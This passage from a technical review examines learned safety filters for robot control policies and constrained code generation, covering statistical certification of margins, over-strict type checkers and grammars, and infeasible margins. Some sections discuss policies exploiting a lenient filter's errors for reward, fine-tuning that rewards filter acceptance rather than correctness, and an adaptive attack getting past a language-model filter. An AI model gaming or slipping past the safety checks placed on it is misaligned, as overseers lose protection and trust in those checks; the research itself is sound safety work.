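Over a whole run, the policy's own behaviour can matter more. The filter changed about 26% of Walker's actions, but 69% of its steps were near the boundary. On most of those steps, the policy itself had proposed an action near the limit, and the filter left the action unchanged. Walker gets more reward by moving faster, so it would probably stay near the limit under any correction rule that allowed it to. Kushwaha and Biron did not compare projection with a deeper correction, so their data can't be used to work out how much of the total risk comes from projection.

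Projection can itself involve selection. The block-stacking filter, for instance, picks the nearest accepted action from many candidates. If the ten actions nearest to an unsafe proposal are also unsafe, and the filter has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each, it picks an unsafe one 65% of the time, as in the first example. Errors on neighbouring actions are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. The usual filter in *FAITH* is a network trained to output a small correction directly. When a search through 1,025 sampled actions replaced that network, the share of safe runs on a simulated driving task fell from 100% to 96.9%. On a simpler task, both versions were always safe. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and three training runs are too few to settle it.

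### Certifying the finished system

If an error rate depends on the policy, engineers can measure it again after training, with the filter running. Kushwaha and Biron turn this into a formal test. The engineer first chooses an acceptable risk of an unsafe run, here 5%, and a list of margins, from eight times the calibrated one down to zero. The test then works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and run it with the largest margin for 300 fresh episodes.
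2. Count the episodes that break a constraint. If the true risk were 5%, we would expect 15, and the chance of 8 or fewer would be below 5%. The margin therefore passes with at most 8.
3. If it passes, test the next smaller margin on 300 new episodes. Stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

The procedure can end up with a margin whose risk is above 5% only if it accepts the first such margin on the list, and the probability of that is at most 5%. This proof makes no assumption about the model. Unlike conformal prediction, it also doesn't require the final system to behave like the one that produced the calibration data, because the test data come from the final system.

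Of 80 policies trained behind the filter, 68 passed. Most of the failures had a true risk too close to 5% to settle with 300 episodes. Of 120 policies trained without the filter, 78 passed without it and 114 passed when it was added afterwards. In 200 further episodes for each certified policy, none was unsafe more than 4% of the time. For the pole on a cart, the largest margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed at the first step. Kushwaha and Biron then tried a second list of margins, which raises the upper bound on the overall chance of a false certificate to 10%.

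The locomotion tasks show that certifying safety can greatly reduce return. The Koopman model describes contact with the ground poorly, and even with more varied data its median coverage was only 0.64 on Walker and 0.53 on HalfCheetah. Adapting the margin during training reduced the share of steps over the speed limit from 31.9% to 2.4% on Walker and from 72.3% to almost zero on HalfCheetah. But a single violation makes a whole episode unsafe, and 80% of Walker's episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah's still contained one. Certified margins, between one and four times as large, cut both figures to 0.1%. Walker's return then fell from 2,546 to 318 and HalfCheetah's from 2,710 to 1,878, largely because the robots moved slowly.

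A certificate covers one fixed policy, one filter and one range of conditions. A quadrotor that was 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's own physical model of the normal quadrotor did not help. Further training also invalidates the certificate, because it changes the policy.

Even this test can become unreliable when it is used to choose among many policies. If an engineer tries 20 policies that are all slightly too risky, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. Choosing whichever policy passes would repeat the original mistake. The 200 further episodes guard against this because they were not used to decide which policies passed.

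### Evidence from other learned filters

The most direct evidence against growing errors comes from *FAITH*, which trained new policies to maximise reward behind a fixed, learned filter. In one task, a point moving along a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. The reward therefore favoured unsafe actions, which is a condition for the selection argument to apply. Even so, of the runs that started where safety was possible, 99.98% were safe. On the driving task, every run was safe.

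This robustness depended on how the filter was trained. Its training data included unsafe actions by earlier policies and runs under its own fallback policy. Without the fallback runs, the average share of safe runs on the first task fell to 84%, with large differences between training runs. A version of the filter that gave safety a quarter of its usual weight kept almost no runs safe. Its policies earned an average return of −208, compared with −219 for the best safe controller, so they gained from the filter's leniency. This is closer to exploitation than anything in the Koopman study, although the paper does not report how often an untrained proposer would have failed behind the same filter.

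Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied four-legged robots that compete to cross each other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They trained one group of policies with a learned safety filter and added the same filter to other policies only after training. In the symmetric version, the policies trained with the filter were safe in 90.0% of games, compared with 84.3% to 91.5% for the others. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the policies trained with the filter were safe in 87.9% of games, compared with 69.1% to 76.6% for the others.

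Training behind the filter therefore did not make the robots less safe, and in the second game it seems to have made them safer, though the training methods also differed in other ways. But a robot that breaks a safety rule in these games loses immediately, so it could gain no reward from the filter's mistakes. The result is consistent with the selection argument, under which problems are expected only when unsafe actions are rewarded.

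Deliberate search for errors in the safe set is easier to see in attacks on language models. On Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer stopped the known attacks but not the one that adapted to the defended model. Without the filter, the adaptive attack was also stronger than the known ones, and the filter had not been trained on it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adaptation.

Designers can try to keep a policy away from states where the filter is likely to be wrong. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a barrier function to steer the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. This directly addresses a shift in behaviour. *V-OCBF* (2025) argues that such barriers often exclude much of the true safe set.

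A designer can also close holes as the system finds them. Shperberg and colleagues record each catastrophic action and the state in which it happened in a table, and no agent that shares the table can take that action in that state again. The number of catastrophes then can't exceed the number of holes, however hard the agents optimise. This works only if the states are discrete and somebody can identify the action that caused each accident. A neural network trained on the same mistakes could cover similar situations, but it might also allow some of those mistakes again.

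### An experiment that could separate shift from exploitation

To find out whether optimisation makes errors worse, researchers would need a simulator in which they know the true safe set. They could freeze a learned filter, train policies to maximise reward with the filter in place, and measure how often it accepts an unsafe proposal as training continues. *FAITH* comes closest to this experiment, but it lacks a comparison group.

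Policies trained with the learned filter could suitably be compared with policies trained with the exact safe set and given the learned filter only afterwards. The second group would also behave differently from the filter's training data, but would have had no chance to learn the filter's mistakes. Researchers would have to match the two groups on how far their actions are from that data and how often they operate near the boundary of the safe set. If the policies trained with the learned filter still got more unsafe actions past it, they would probably be exploiting its errors. If both groups did equally badly, the shift in behaviour would be enough to explain the errors.

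As a further check, researchers could replace the filter with a second one that has the same overall error rate but was trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. A policy that had learned the first filter's mistakes should be safer with the second, unless both filters make the same mistakes. Repeating the experiment with projection, a fallback and a deeper correction would also show how much the choice of correction matters once the policy has adapted to it.

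## What a safe set that is too strict costs

An engineer who fears that a proposer will find unsafe options in the estimated safe set can shrink the set, with a wider margin or a more cautious rule book. The smaller set excludes some options that are safe. Minimal correction seems to limit the loss, because it moves a wrongly refused proposal only to the nearest permitted option. If an action's value changes by at most K per unit of distance, a needless correction of length r reduces the value by at most Kr. In the example with two motor commands, raising the required score from 4 to 4.2 moves an action that scored 4 by only 0.09.

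This argument holds only if nearby options are about as good as the original, which often isn't true of text. The smaller set must also contain an option that the system can carry out, and it may not if the system's motors or brakes are weak.

### A type checker that refuses valid programs

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) compares three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the target language allows, and those the filter permits. A filter is sound if it permits only valid programs, and complete if it permits all valid programs. The paper's main test used a type-checking filter for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that restricts what kind of value each variable can hold. This filter is close to sound but incomplete. For example, it rejects forward references, in which a program uses a function before defining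 it.

Six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters attempted the 159 problems in HumanEval with and without the filter, ten times at each of three levels of randomness, producing about 57,000 programs. Two of the models wrote about 47,000 more for MBPP, a set of 390 short programming tasks. A program counted as working if it passed all its tests. The table gives percentages at the lowest level of randomness.

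| Model and benchmark | Working, no filter | Working, filter | Compiled, no filter | Compiled, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HumanEval | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, HumanEval | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
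| CodeLlama-34B, HumanEval | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 50.4 | 44.9 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5 | 70.1 | 96.4 | 87.5 |

The models produced more working programs without the filter at every level of randomness, and 22 of the 24 differences were statistically significant. Part of the loss came from unfinished programs. On HumanEval, Qwen ran out of time or tokens in 3.5% of its attempts with the filter and in almost none without it. The filter software also crashed on some programs, so not all of the ten-point gap came from the filter's strictness.

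One problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the filter, Gemma-2-2B wrote a loop that called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined that function further down, which is valid TypeScript. The filter allowed the letters `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts with them, but blocked the rest of `isPalindrome`. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is "not a number". It later defined a helper called `isN` for the missing logic but never called it. The program compiled and gave wrong answers. On other problems, the same forced choice led the model to repeat itself until it reached the limit.

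Masking makes the smallest change in KL divergence at each of these steps. The trap resembles the PyTorch example, in which the model could not get from `matrix` to the right function, except that the blocked function in that example really was unavailable. Backtracking might let the model define `isPalindrome` first, but the filter would still rule out the good program to which the model gave a higher probability.

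Biagiola and colleagues call this effect incompleteness bias. At the lowest level of randomness, the model assigned clearly lower probability to filtered programs than to unfiltered ones on 22% of tasks, averaged over the models and benchmarks, and there was no clear difference on 76%. When Gemma-2-2B solved a problem both with and without the filter, the two sets of programs were almost equally likely. This suggests that the filter does harm mainly where it blocks what the model would have written.

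### Why an earlier test found a benefit

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, developed this filter and found that it raised Qwen's share of working programs on HumanEval from 79.6% to 81.8%. Because their software did not cover all of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled without the filter and used the filter only to regenerate those that failed to compile. Of the 21 Qwen programs that compiled only after regeneration, 15 also passed their tests.

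Biagiola and colleagues applied the filter to every program, including the large majority that would have compiled anyway, so the two results are compatible. An incomplete filter can help repair known failures even if it does harm when applied to everything. But limiting the filter to known failures requires an exact check of the finished output before anyone uses it, which is possible for code but not for a car that is already moving.

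### A complete grammar and a single forbidden space

Biagiola and colleagues tested a complete filter on TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough to cover fully. They then removed one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of documents that exactly matched the reference answer on 100 tasks, each repeated ten times.

| Filter | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
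|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Dotted keys forbidden | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Space before "=" forbidden | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, since about 40% of its unfiltered documents were invalid. It had no effect on the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding the space before an equals sign changes the grammar by one symbol and doesn't limit what a document can express, but it ruined the largest model's output, mostly because 87% of its attempts ran out of time. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm, probably because the models seldom needed them, whereas they put that space before almost every equals sign. The harm a strict rule does therefore depends on how often good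 proposals break it, not on how many options it forbids.

Biagiola and colleagues still recommend putting soundness before completeness, which guarantees that every finished program is valid. Their results support this advice only if nothing else will check the program. The TOML grammar, which is complete but not sound because it lets a document define the same key twice, never did any harm.

They also tried fine-tuning two models to write programs that the TypeScript filter accepts. Qwen's filtered score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with 82.0% without the filter. For Gemma-2-2B the gap nearly closed, but only because the unfiltered score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training rewarded acceptance by the filter, not correct answers, so a program like the one with the unused `isN` helper would have earned full reward. The training tasks came from the test benchmarks, so the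 gains may be smaller on new tasks.

In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) replace the mask with feedback. Their tool fills the gaps in an unfinished Rust program with placeholders and runs the ordinary compiler on the result. They designed it never to reject a program that the model could still complete, and proved this for a small Rust-like language. When the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and can rewrite earlier lines, which a mask would leave in place. In most combinations of model and task, this reduced compilation failures and produced more working programs than feedback on finished files did.

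### Margins that leave no available action

In control, a small change in an action usually has a small effect, so a safe set that is too strict often does little harm. Kamaldar simulated a car following another at a required time gap, with unknown drag. The assumed bound on the drag parameters was about twice their true size. A filter with a worst-case margin kept the car an average of 6.27 metres further back than the rule required, compared with 0.53 metres for a filter that estimated the drag during the drive. But in a test where a drone had to fly through a narrow gate, the worst-case filter failed completely.

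A margin can leave the filter with no permitted action. In the example with two motor commands, suppose neither command can exceed 1.5. The highest possible score is then 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.5. With a required score of 4, a margin of 0.5 leaves exactly one action, and a larger margin leaves none. Projection is then undefined, because an empty set has no nearest point.

The permitted set can be empty even when a safe action exists, as Kamaldar warns. One example is the car whose barrier condition was u ≤ 4d − 4s, where u is its acceleration, d its distance from the wall and s its speed. At 5 m/s and 4.2 metres from the wall, it has to brake at 3.2 m/s² or more, and its brakes can deliver 4 m/s². If the designer allows for a slope that could add 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration, the required braking rises to 4.2 m/s² and the program has no solution. Yet full braking would stop the car in just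 under 4.2 metres even on the slope.

Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, point out that margins based on estimation error are largest at the start, before the system has collected any data. Their safety theorem assumes that the program always has a solution. But omitting the margin can be dangerous too. In their simulation, a controller with a wrong, fixed parameter and no margin left the safe set after 4.54 seconds, while one with a margin and an improving estimate stayed inside. (The comparison changed both features at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.)

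The problem is worse when a system must satisfy several rules at once. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) shows that adding a margin to each of two barrier conditions can leave no input that satisfies both, even if some input did before. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a system is to such a conflict by calculating the largest surplus with which a single available input can satisfy every condition. If this value is negative, no available input satisfies them all.

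In one simulation, four drones had to stay within radio range of each other without colliding. In all 20 runs of a demanding task, the filter that made the smallest correction reached a state with no permitted action after about 32 seconds. A controller that predicted the surplus one step ahead intervened one or two seconds earlier and completed every run. In an easier task, this controller never needed to intervene. The 20 runs started from almost the same positions, so they amount to little more than one scenario. But they show that making the smallest correction can lead to a state with no permitted action even without an added margin.

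### A limit on needless interventions

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, try to limit strictness directly. Their filter predicts the state after the proposed action and samples N sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence keeps the system safe, the filter allows the proposed action and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise it follows the backup stored earlier.

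If more than a share ε of possible samples were safe, the chance of drawing N independent samples that are all unsafe would be less than (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.1, 350 samples bring this chance below 10⁻¹⁶. Park and colleagues use a looser general bound, which requires 757 samples. An intervention is therefore strong evidence that safe sequences are rare among the possible samples, but not that none exists, since a narrow escape route might make up far less than 10% of them.

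The paper's own test ran two sampling methods from the same grid of positions, with 757 samples each. The first method intervened in 4,672 positions and the second in 5,730. At least 1,058 of the second method's interventions were therefore unnecessary, because the first method had found a safe sequence in those positions. Both methods still satisfied the bound easily, because at most 0.4% of further samples were safe in any position where they intervened.

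In a second simulation, five cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights. Without the filter, 15 of 100 cases ended in a collision. The filter prevented all 15, but it intervened in 38 cases, needlessly in 23 of them.

### When strictness is worth its price

In that simulation, 23 needless interventions were the price of preventing 15 collisions. The filter is worth using if preventing a collision is worth more than about 1.5 needless interventions, which is clearly true if an intervention only makes a car slow down. More generally, let p be the probability that a refused proposal is unsafe, n the cost of a needless correction and L the cost of a missed one. If corrections always work, refusing is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)n, or

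p > n/(n + L).

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, the filter should block any proposed action with more than about a 0.1% chance of causing a crash.

For code, the comparison is less favourable. Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,770 unfiltered programs for HumanEval, of which 539 did not compile. The TypeScript filter's checker also rejected 982 of the 4,231 that compiled, so at most 35% of the programs it rejected were invalid. Even if both kinds of error were equally harmful, p would have to exceed 50% to justify rejection. In practice a missed error may be less harmful, because the compiler reports it and the model can try again, while a needless correction can produce a wrong program that compiles.

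A margin also reduces performance more in some tasks than in others. In the maze simulations by Trakas and colleagues, the largest margin eliminated breaches of the barrier condition and made the crossing take only 12% longer than the 48.7 seconds it took without a margin. For the simulated Walker robot, certified margins removed most of the return.

Minimal correction limits how far a proposal moves, but it doesn't limit the harm when the proposal was right and the set was wrong. The size of the corrections is therefore a poor measure of what strictness costs. A designer would need to measure several other things:

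- **Good proposals refused.** The designer can run the proposer without the filter, in simulation or with an exact check afterwards, and count how many good proposals the filter would have refused.
- **Results with and without the filter.** Passing the filter's own test is not enough. CodeLlama's programs compiled more often with the type checker but worked less often.
- **Remaining control.** *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) describes a way to compare the control that a margin demands with what the motors can supply, over a whole region and in advance. While the system runs, a test from *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) can distinguish a real lack of control from a failure of the software that solves the program.
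- **The cost of each error.** This has to include indirect costs, such as a pilot switching off a filter that interrupts too often.
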